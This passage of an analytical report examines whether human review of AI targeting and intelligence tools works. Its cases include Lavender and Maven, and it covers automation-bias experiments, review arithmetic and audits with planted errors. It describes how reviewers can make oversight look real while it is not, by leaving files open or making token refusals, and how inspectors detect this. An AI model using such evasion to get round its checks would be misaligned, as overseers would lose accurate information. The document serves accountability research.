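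The Lavender report gives higher figures. Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked. It accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders.

A fixed ceiling on civilian deaths can help commanders apply the rule of proportionality if it is used only to rule strikes out, because they still have to weigh each strike that falls below it. If it is used as a general permission, whoever sets it has done the weighing in advance, for people whose military importance may differ greatly. Even with a whole afternoon to review it, a reviewer would then have approved a strike on a junior member's home that was likely to kill four of his children, because the order allowed it.

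The Israeli army's bombing of what it called "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings, is one reason not to attribute all of the destruction in Gaza to software. By the army's own count, these made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army bombed them mainly to put pressure on Palestinian society, while the Air Force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. If the sources are right, these attacks followed from a policy that careful review of each nominated target would not have changed.

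### The military's denial and later evidence

The Israeli military said in a statement on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". In the same statement, a senior intelligence official said that the resulting strikes caused minimal harm to non-combatants.

The Israeli military responded differently about Lavender, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to International Business Times' *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It described its software as information management tools that help analysts. It also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

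The military's rules may well require an independent examination even if officers spent 20 seconds on it. Its denial that AI identifies militants is harder to reconcile with a system that scores people from 1 to 100. The military could argue that the software only ranks people and that an analyst identifies the militants. That argument depends on what the analyst does, and the military has not published review times or refusal rates that would show this.

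Some later evidence supports parts of the reports. In December 2024 the *New York Times*, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives. The military acknowledged its rules had changed but said it still followed the law. The Conversation also cites a Middle East Eye report that reviewing every target was "not feasible at all".

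Abraham identified the commander of Unit 8200 as the author of a pseudonymous 2021 book on humans and machines. The book describes a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and proposes a machine that could generate thousands of them. It is good evidence that a senior officer wanted such a system, but not of how the army used one two years later.

The evidence for the other details is weaker. Fortune cautioned that the sources were unnamed and their claims unverified, and no public document appears to confirm the 10 percent error rate or the 20-second reviews. The sources had first-hand knowledge and took a risk by talking, which makes them more credible. But they were few, they may have been more critical than their colleagues, and the Lavender account mainly covers the first weeks of the war. An overseer can reasonably treat the Gospel's role and the looser limits on civilian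 deaths as well supported, and the 20-second reviews as one officer's credible account of his own work.

### The pace of strikes on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026), published by the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 11 March the US total had passed 5,500 and Israel had struck another 3,400 targets.

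The first day was exceptional. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that after three weeks the US campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) gives Central Command's total as of 9 April as more than 13,000 targets, an average of about 320 a day. The Israeli military reported a similar rate for the first weeks of its war in Gaza.

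Accounts of what AI contributed differ. The *Washington Post*, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven, "powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets" and supplied their coordinates and order of priority. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) attributes that report to three people familiar with the system. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, so even by this account AI may not have proposed most of them.

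Central Command describes a smaller role for AI. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI screened incoming data and generated "points of interest" for analysts but did not make targeting decisions (*US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, 2026). Manson's anonymous sources called Claude central to the campaign, but Defense One describes it as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not recommend targets. Defense One's account is plausible because much of Maven is older than any language model.

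How analysts used the software's output matters more to an overseer than what the output was called. If software gives an analyst a ranked list of "points of interest" with coordinates, and the analyst passes most of them on, the list is effectively a set of target nominations. If the analyst investigates each one from scratch, it is closer to triage. None of these accounts makes clear which of these the analysts did.

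### The sworn statement about Grok

In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made a sworn statement in a Mississippi lawsuit over the gas turbines that power a data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026), Stanley wrote that Maven's "frontier workflows" had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. He said this showed the efficiency that Grok Gov, a government version of xAI's model, had made possible.

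Stanley was in a position to know and made the statement under oath, so it is strong evidence that the military used Grok in Maven, but much weaker evidence of what Grok did. "Frontier workflows" could include several models, and the March reports named Claude. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes Stanley listing functions such as military planning, writing reports and predicting supply needs. Grok could have helped with all 2,000 strikes by drafting paperwork, without proposing any targets.

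The figure of 2,000 also looks like the total for the whole US campaign at that point. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) put the total at more than 2,000 on 5 March, the day after the 96 hours ended. Stanley therefore seems to have credited Maven's workflows with nearly every strike, including those on targets that planners had chosen long before. He also had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance, since the government was trying to stop a lawsuit that threatened the data centre's power supply. The declaration names none of the 2,000 targets, as Common Dreams points out, so outsiders can't check what Grok contributed to any of them.

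### What officials say about human decisions

US officials have consistently said that people make the lethal decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said on 11 March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). In April he said "humans are always in the loop", as The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports. No public evidence contradicts these statements.

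But his assurance would be true whether a review took half an hour or 20 seconds. Cooper also said that AI could reduce work that had taken hours or days to seconds. Reviewers might have gained time if he meant sorting satellite images, but they must have lost it if he meant the whole process from detection to approval.

Defense One infers that US forces chose targets faster than they could check them, because they bombed a girls' school in Minab that had once been part of a military base. The inference is uncertain because a database entry can be years out of date even when an army works slowly, as in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

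### How many reviewers a campaign needs

The number of reviewers an army needs working at once is the number of recommendations arriving per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes. If software produced 1,000 recommendations an hour, a single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each, barely enough to read an address. If each review took 30 minutes, the army would need 500 reviewers working at once.

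At 1,000 recommendations a day, the work becomes manageable. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working 12-hour shifts. At 300 to 500 a day, the later pace in Iran, 13 to 21 people would be enough. The United States had about 50,000 service members in the Middle East at the time, so it could have staffed careful reviews at that pace.

These numbers would be higher if more people reviewed each file or if reviewers refused some nominations. If a second analyst and a lawyer also spent half an hour each on every file, reviewing 1,000 a day would take 125 people. Published totals count only targets that forces struck, so they leave out refused nominations. If reviewers refused one nomination in five, they would have to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, which would take 52 people even with one reviewer per file.

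Nominations also arrive unevenly. With the 42 reviewers split evenly between day and night shifts, 21 would be on duty at a time and could complete 42 reviews an hour. If 300 nominations arrived together, the last would wait about seven hours. That is too long when the target is a mobile missile launcher, so a commander could have it reviewed first, keep extra reviewers on call or accept a shorter review of it.

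An overseer who knows how fast targets are nominated and how many people review them can use this arithmetic to rule out careful review, but not to confirm it, since 42 people can approve files without reading them. The arithmetic is also of limited use for targets that planners prepared in advance. Caine said the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning, and that strikes from the ground hit hundreds of preplanned targets. The Israeli military said it had worked with the Americans "for thousands of hours" on a target bank, according to Hvylya's *1,000 targets in 24 hours*.

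If planners had prepared 1,000 targets over six months, they would have reviewed an average of between five and six a day. One person could have spent half an hour on each and finished in under three hours a day. Dividing the first day's strikes by 24 hours therefore gives the rate at which the strikes were carried out, not the rate at which anyone reviewed the targets.

Targets prepared in advance need to be rechecked, because a building may have changed hands since the original review. Even at five minutes per target, checking recent imagery for 1,000 targets takes about 83 hours, or one 12-hour shift for seven people. An overseer should ask when each target was last checked as well as when it was first reviewed.

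Advance planning also explains less as a campaign goes on. President Trump reportedly said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target", but US forces struck about 7,500 more targets over the next four weeks. He may have been exaggerating, or many of these later targets may have come from the old target bank. But if staff found most of them during the war, they had days or hours to review them instead of months, and an overseer most needs the review records from this period.

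### Signs that review is nominal

An overseer who can't sit in the targeting room can look for these signs in its records:

- Reviewers approve nearly everything. This could mean that the nominations are very good, so the overseer has to compare the approval rate with the software's error rate. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers refuse only five, at least 95 of the errors got through.
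- Review times hardly vary. A radar on an empty hill should take less time than a flat in an occupied building. If both take 20 seconds, the reviewer is probably not looking at who lives in the building.
- The records contain no refusals, or the refusals don't last. A rejected target may reappear an hour later with the same evidence and a different reviewer.
- Commanders set quotas, or judge staff by the number of targets they produce. These may appear in briefing slides and performance reports even if no order mentions them.
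- Reviewers approve targets without opening the original image or message. Software can log this automatically.

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation. If analysts discard weak nominations early, a commander may properly approve almost all of the rest. The overseer should therefore count refusals at every stage. Zero refusals across thousands of nominations is much harder to explain, particularly if testing has shown that the software makes mistakes. Quotas are a warning even if the approval rate looks healthy, because staff can meet them by nominating weaker targets.

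Officers will also adapt once they know what inspectors measure. They can leave a file open for ten minutes while they do something else, or refuse a few obvious errors each week. Cheating is harder if inspectors pick 100 approved nominations at random and have experienced analysts from another unit repeat the reviews, using only the evidence available at the time of the original review. If those analysts would have refused 15, the unit has a problem that inspectors might not see from its review times.

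Overseeing these reviews depends on records that link each nomination to the person who reviewed it and any software that produced it. Without that link, an inspector can't compare how often reviewers reject the software's nominations with how often they reject those of human analysts. The US military told Airwars that it lacks this link for past strikes.

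## Whether reviewers notice a machine's mistakes

A reviewer with enough time and the right evidence may still approve a wrong target because the software proposed it. This automation bias is the main reason to doubt that human review catches errors. Reviewers can also reject a machine's advice when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Either mistake can kill people, as when an officer approves a strike on a family because the software has labelled their house a headquarters, or ignores a correct warning that a building is a clinic.

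### How an experiment tells the two apart

An experimenter can ask an analyst to classify a vehicle without help, then show the analyst advice chosen in advance to be right or wrong, and ask again. Switching from a correct answer to match wrong advice suggests automation bias. Keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice suggests algorithm aversion. Trials in which the advice agrees with the first answer show neither, because the analyst has no reason to change it.

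Following wrong advice can be reasonable. If software is right nine times in ten and an analyst who can't check the image is right seven times in ten, the analyst does best by always following the software, even though that means accepting all its errors. An experiment is a fair test of bias only if the analyst had evidence that could have exposed the error.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The before-and-after design measures only errors of commission, so it can't show whether an analyst would have noticed a rocket launcher that the software never flagged.

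### Experiments with the public

The largest military experiment of this type is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They had 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten trials, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most trials, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

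People switched in 23 percent of the trials with advice. Those who knew least about AI switched in about 20 percent of trials with AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so switching alone doesn't show bias. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The study is better evidence about who follows AI advice than about how often a competent analyst would accept an AI's errors.

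Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much heavier reliance in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In their first experiment, 135 people watched eight images flash past, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which it had been, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, but nobody told the participants that its opinions were random.

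When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 72 percent before its advice and fell to 54 percent in these trials. These figures imply that people kept some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they gave up about 72 percent of their wrong answers, but they also gave up about 53 percent of their right ones.

The researchers did not try to copy military procedure, and participants could check the robot's assessment only against a fading memory. Analysts who can reopen the original image are better able to check a machine's output than the participants were, but those who see only a risk score may be less able to.

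A language model can also give a fluent justification for a wrong answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that this fluency may worsen automation bias. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who answered medical questions with AI's help checked facts less and did worse. These experiments used civilian tasks, and none gave trained analysts a model's summary of intercepted messages, which is the test an overseer of Maven would most want to see.

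### Cadets at West Point

Few experiments have used people with military training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its experiment as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same aircraft task. The researchers compared their results with those of 702 people from the nine-country survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The comparison included only the easier trials, in which a careful person could check the answer against a guide.

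Kahn and her co-authors report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but no less averse to algorithms.

The first conclusion holds, but the percentages seem too low. The researchers seem to have divided by all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of every nine trials, there should be about 524 such trials, and the paper reports 516. Only about half of these contained wrong advice, so cadets followed wrong advice roughly 8 percent of the time. The paper's regression, which covers only trials with wrong advice, gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

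The aversion figure is much less reliable. If about 258 of the cadets' trials contained correct advice, the 229 recorded rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90 percent of it. More likely, the researchers counted every unchanged answer as a rejection, even when the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. If so, the figure is a poor measure of distrust.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, although the gap in automation bias remained after the regression adjusted for this. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin accept that they can't prove training made the difference. Their cadets were also students answering ten questions, so the results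 may not apply to officers at the end of a 12-hour shift.

### Patriot and Aegis

How people rely on a machine also depends on their organisation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the US Army used its Patriot air defence system with how the US Navy used Aegis. Both systems can fire automatically, and they identify aircraft and rank threats in much the same way.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default for its Patriot missile system because a ballistic missile leaves crews very little time. Critics said training consisted of rote drills and gave little practice in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews more reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed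 the wrong identification before it fired.

The Navy gave its sailors more of the work. On an Aegis ship, several qualified people help identify each radar contact, and they can do so by hand even in an automatic mode. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one.

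The West Point paper treats the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output. The 2024 comparison also describes a bias against the automation, but adds that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The difference matters for prevention because a clearer display might help a crew that misread the screen but would do little for one that distrusted it.

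A handful of accidents can't show which service had the safer approach. Patriot also faced faster threats, and the Navy manual that best documents the service's scepticism dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident. Although the manual warns sailors that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty, it states that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

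The comparison gives overseers a reason to check more than whether a person must press the button. The default mode, the training drills and the instructions for doubtful cases all affect what that person is likely to do.

### Whether requiring review can make things worse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidance documents and similar texts and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. Because the rules make a faulty system look safe, agencies adopt systems they should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the output.

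The promise of human review could lead an army to adopt a targeting system that makes more errors than the analysts it replaces. Suppose the system produces 1,000 nominations and 100 are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors and approve all the correct nominations, about 5 percent of the approved targets are wrong. That is better than the software's 10 percent, but suppose the analysts were wrong only 3 percent of the time. If the commander would have refused the software without review, the promise of review has raised the error rate from 3 percent to about 5 percent, even though reviewers caught 50 errors.

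Green's critics can reply that this is an argument only against bad review, and that people may do much better with time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse. The experiments offer some support. Cadets who could check the aircraft's shape followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time, while Holbrook's participants, who had nothing to check, gave up more than half of their right answers. The people and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Neither experiment tested the authority to refuse, since no participant had a superior waiting for a target.

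Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, agree with Green. They cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Review can still be useful, because a reviewed system can do worse than the best analyst and still do better than the unreviewed software. The survey also found that combining the two produced gains where the AI did not outperform people, and losses where it did. Review may therefore help most with software that is worse than the analysts, as Maven was in its early tests.

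The reply to Green is convincing about what review could achieve, but it doesn't show that armies provide the conditions it requires. For example, one officer described 20-second checks of Lavender's output. However, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing later *Washington Post* reporting, think accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect.

Green would allow both algorithms and human review, but he wants an agency to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the planned review works, and to get public approval before using it. An army could hardly publish the weaknesses of its targeting software during a war, but it could show the evidence to an inspector or a legislative committee with security clearance. It would first have to find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

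### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An inspector can estimate how often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes by mixing known errors into their ordinary work. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Suppose inspectors add 100 false nominations to the 1,000 real ones in the earlier example, and reviewers reject 50 of the false ones. The reviewers also reject some real nominations, and a later check confirms that 50 of those nominations were wrong. Since reviewers caught half of the planted errors, an inspector can estimate that they also caught about half of the real ones. There were therefore probably about 100 real errors, of which reviewers missed about 50. Without the planted errors, the inspector would have no way to estimate how many mistakes the reviewers had missed.

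The estimate is rough because, with only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, and the number of missed errors anywhere from about 33 to 75. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If inspectors plant errors such as a hospital marked as a target despite the red cross on its roof, while the software's real mistakes are men who share a fighter's name, the measured catch rate will be far too high.

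Inspectors need some further precautions:

- The software must block every planted nomination from reaching a weapon, even if all the reviewers approve it.
- Inspectors should also plant nominations that they know to be correct. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error and be useless.
- Commanders should not rank individual reviewers by the results, or staff will warn each other about the fakes.

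Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review the West Point paper cites, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 good nominations in a row may stop looking closely. Planting errors breaks up such runs, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

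### Other remedies

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the usual remedies into those that make users weigh the evidence themselves and those that help users judge how reliable the system is.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's advice belongs to the first group. It is not enough by itself. In all three experiments with aircraft or drone images, participants answered first, and some still dropped right answers for wrong advice. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the order helps. Answering first does create a record that lets an inspector see each time a reviewer changed their mind to match the software. It can't work for every task, because no analyst could judge a million images before software picks 50 of them.

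Displayed uncertainty belongs to the second group. The West Point cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that trained users pay attention to reliability labels, but the advice was right or wrong at random under either label, so the cadets gave more trust to "tested" advice that was no better. Before an army displays a confidence score, testers need to check that nominations marked 90 percent certain are right about nine times in ten.

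Explanations can make a machine's mistakes harder to notice. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, report that detailed explanations can overload people and push them towards accepting the output. *The Decision to Verify* cites a study in which explanations from ChatGPT made people less accurate when its answers were wrong. Giving reviewers a link to the original photograph is probably safer than giving them the model's written justification, because they may see in the photograph that the model's conclusion is wrong.

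There is less evidence for rotating reviewers, which none of these experiments tested. A fresh reviewer is less tired and hasn't built up trust during a long run of good nominations, but may not know that a warehouse became a school last year. A unit could compare the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch in their first and sixth hours, and rotate them if the share falls.

The case for training is stronger but still incomplete. The cadets' results are encouraging, and the Patriot crews show the danger of drills that reward speed. There is reason to be wary of short courses, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI followed an AI's advice more often than those with almost none. An army could test a course by giving it to a random half of its new reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

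## Checking automated surveillance and intelligence triage

Reviewers can only catch mistakes in the material they see, and they never see most of what an intelligence agency collects. Software filters, translates and ranks the material first. An error at that stage can hide a real warning or put an innocent person under suspicion.

### One phone call, from collection to report

Suppose an agency is watching an arms dealer abroad, and his cousin phones him about a delivery. The agency collects the call because the dealer's number is on its list of targets. A filter then discards recordings that seem useless, such as silence, spam and duplicates. If the line is bad enough, the filter may treat the call as noise and delete it.

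Speech software transcribes an intercepted call, and translation software turns the transcript into English. The Intercept reported in 2015, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was already converting calls into rough, searchable text. If the software translates a slang word for rockets as "pipes", an analyst who searches for mentions of weapons won't find the call.

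Next, a model ranks the day's calls. If 5,000 arrive and the analysts have time for 200, a call ranked 900th stays available in the database but will probably never be opened. Other software links each call to a person. If the cousin borrowed a neighbour's phone, the call may go into the neighbour's file, making the neighbour look suspicious and hiding the cousin from the analysts. Even if the call makes the top 200, a language model may condense all 200 into one page and leave out the cousin's remark that the dealer had cancelled the delivery.

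The filter, the ranking and the summary therefore each determine what analysts or commanders will never see. Translation and linking do so indirectly, because the ranking depends on their output.

Satellite images go through a similar process. Rear Admiral Michael Baker of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, said in June 2026 that computer vision runs on an image first and is "already helping me to know which images to look at" (MeriTalk, *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*).

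The software's share of these choices will probably grow. NGA director Bredenkamp told Congress in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026) that she expects the agency's data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If an agency's analysts can examine 4 percent of its material today, the same number of analysts could examine only about 1.3 percent after the volume triples.

Even without automated triage, analysts would leave most images unopened and choose the rest by habit or order of arrival. Bredenkamp's predecessor, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, wanted to prevent images from "falling on the cutting room floor", according to AFCEA's *Terabytes From Space* (2025). A ranking model only has to choose better than analysts would without it, but it is difficult to find out whether it does.

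### Why omissions are harder to audit than false alarms

A false alarm leaves a record that an inspector can examine, because the software raised a flag, an analyst looked into it, and someone noted why they closed the case. When the software misses a message that mattered, nobody opens a case for the inspector to examine.

Checking for missed messages also takes far more reading than checking for false alarms. Suppose a system ranks a million messages, of which 100 matter, and analysts read the top 10,000. Those include 60 of the important messages, and the other 40 are among the 990,000 that nobody reads. An inspector can estimate how many of the top 10,000 are false alarms by reading 200 of them, which takes an afternoon. But only about one in 25,000 of the unread messages matters, so by the rule of three, the inspector would have to read roughly 74,000 of them for a 95 percent chance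 of finding even one. At a minute each, that takes more than 1,200 hours, and finding one message would hardly show whether the system had missed 20 or 200.

Some of the missed messages may no longer exist, because privacy rules often require an agency to delete what it doesn't need. Deletion protects the people in the recordings, but it also removes evidence of the filter's mistakes. An agency could keep a sealed sample of discarded material for auditors only, though this means holding private conversations that it has no other reason to keep.

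For a cheaper test, inspectors can plant 50 realistic messages at the point of collection, in the dialects and slang that real targets use, and count how many reach an analyst. If 30 do, the system probably loses about 40 percent of messages like those.

Inspectors can also work backwards from an attack or an arrest, searching the archive for relevant items the agency already held and finding the step at which each one dropped out. This works only for events that became known, so it won't reveal a plot that the agency missed and that failed for other reasons. A third method is to run a different model over the discarded material and have analysts read the items it ranks highly. This will find little if the two models learned from the same examples.

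### Ten thousand flags for a hundred people

False alarms are easier to count, but there can be a great many of them. Suppose software screens 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are of real interest. It detects 99 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 of the right people and 9,999 of the wrong ones, so the share of flags that are right is:

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

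About one flag in 100 is right, even though the software is 99 percent accurate. This is because the base rate, the share of people who are of interest before any screening, is very low in this case. The software wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, and these false flags far outnumber all the people the agency wants.

Suppose each flagged person goes through a second check with the same error rates, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. About 98 people of real interest and 100 others remain flagged, so roughly half the flags are right. A third such check would leave 97 people of real interest and one other. Each extra check also loses about one person of real interest.

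The improvement depends almost entirely on the second check being independent of the first. If both rely on the same mistranslated calls, the second may confirm half of the false flags. About 5,000 people would then remain wrongly flagged alongside the 98 flagged correctly, so only 2 percent of the remaining flags would be right.

Properly checking all 10,098 flags, at 15 minutes each, would occupy 63 analysts for a 40-hour week. An agency short of analysts might raise the threshold for flagging and miss more people of interest, or it might act on unchecked flags. The harm from mistaken flags depends heavily on how they are used. Nearly 10,000 mistaken entries would waste time and invade privacy on a list for further reading, but would be catastrophic on a list of people to detain or attack.

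SKYNET, a similar NSA program, looked for al-Qaeda couriers in the records of about 55 million Pakistani mobile phones, according to 2012 slides that The Intercept published in 2015. One version missed half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of other phones, which would come to about 99,000. A better version cut the false alarm rate to 0.008 percent, or about 4,400 phones. The miss rates for both versions are very rough estimates because so few couriers were known.

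SKYNET gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His job involved interviewing militants, so his travel and contacts resembled a courier's. More phone records would only have strengthened the suspicion, but anyone who looked up his job could have explained the pattern. The slides don't show that anyone was attacked because of a SKYNET score.

### Intelligence reports that no person has handled

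In May 2025 Whitworth acknowledged that some of what NGA's models detect needs corroboration before anyone briefs a combatant commander or the president (ExecutiveGov, 2025). A few weeks later, he announced that NGA was already circulating "100 percent machine-generated" products. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, he wanted senior readers to know this so that they could "possibly ask additional questions".

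Each of these products carries a label with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or both. Software fills in the label from the product's contents. NGA declined to release the label or its full wording.

The label is useful because a commander should treat an unchecked detection differently from an analyst's judgement. But from what Whitworth described, the reader would not learn how often the model is wrong in that terrain, or whether another source supports the detection. The label can also get lost when a staff officer copies coordinates from the product into a target file. The White House has withdrawn the 2024 framework that required a warning on purely AI-based reports, so NGA's label seems to depend on the agency's own policy.

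NGA's plan for June 2026 is less clear. Tom's Hardware reports that Maven was to begin sending combatant commanders wholly machine-generated intelligence by that month, but the remark it cites, from Whitworth's June 2025 speech, was about products already in circulation. Politico had printed the June 2026 date in September 2025. There may have been a separate plan for language models to write the reports, or someone may have confused June 2025 with June 2026.

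No public statement appears to confirm that the change happened. Whitworth left NGA in November 2025, and the March 2026 memo moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's central AI office. Bredenkamp told Congress in April that analysts use computer vision to "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence", but did not mention reports that no analyst had seen. In June, Baker also described an analyst working out what each image meant. None of this shows that NGA has stopped sending out the machine-generated products it announced in 2025. A congressional committee could settle the question by asking how many went out each month and how many later proved wrong.

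NGA has a process for approving models, with evaluation criteria and a standard model card that summarizes what a model is for and how it performed in tests. It had accredited two models, including one from its own part of Maven, by the time of Whitworth's account in MeriTalk. It is unclear how many other models the agency uses. Whitworth told the AFCEA conference that NGA's legal role in setting AI standards for other agencies is "only a coordination responsibility", so NGA probably can't stop another agency from using a poor model.

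### Language models at the CIA and the NSA

The CIA built a language model tool called Osiris for public and commercially available information. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the intelligence agencies used it. Osiris writes summaries with notes on their sources, and analysts can ask it follow-up questions. Analysts can use the notes to check what is in a summary, but not to find what Osiris left out.

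General Timothy Haugh, then director of the NSA, said in 2024 that more than 7,000 of the agency's analysts were using generative AI tools. Both figures are two years old, and current use is probably wider. Neither agency appears to have published how often its tools invent or omit information. The figures also don't separate analysts who use the tools on intercepted messages from those who use them to write code or edit their writing, which would need much less oversight.

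### Section 702 after it lapsed

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the US law most relevant to intercepted messages. It lets agencies compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news summary based on government and advocacy documents. If an American emails a target, the agencies collect that message too.

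Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted to renew it for 18 months without changes, but conservative Republicans insisted on reforms such as requiring a warrant to search Americans' messages (Grayer, *FISA*, 2026). Congress first extended the deadline by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026). It later extended it again, but another attempt failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, and the authority lapsed on 12 June.

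Collection continued anyway, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's approval of the program outlasts the statute. The court, a panel of federal judges that meets in secret, approves the program for up to a year at a time. It last did so in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that this allows collection until 17 March 2027. The heads of the intelligence agencies want Congress to restore the law sooner, perhaps through the annual defence bill, but the negotiators had not settled this by 18 November.

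The lapse therefore hasn't ended the program or the court's role in it. The court reviews the government's certifications, which set out the categories of intelligence that agencies may collect, and regularly checks whether the agencies comply, as Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) describes. It also approves the procedures for choosing targets, searching the data and deleting what the agencies don't need.

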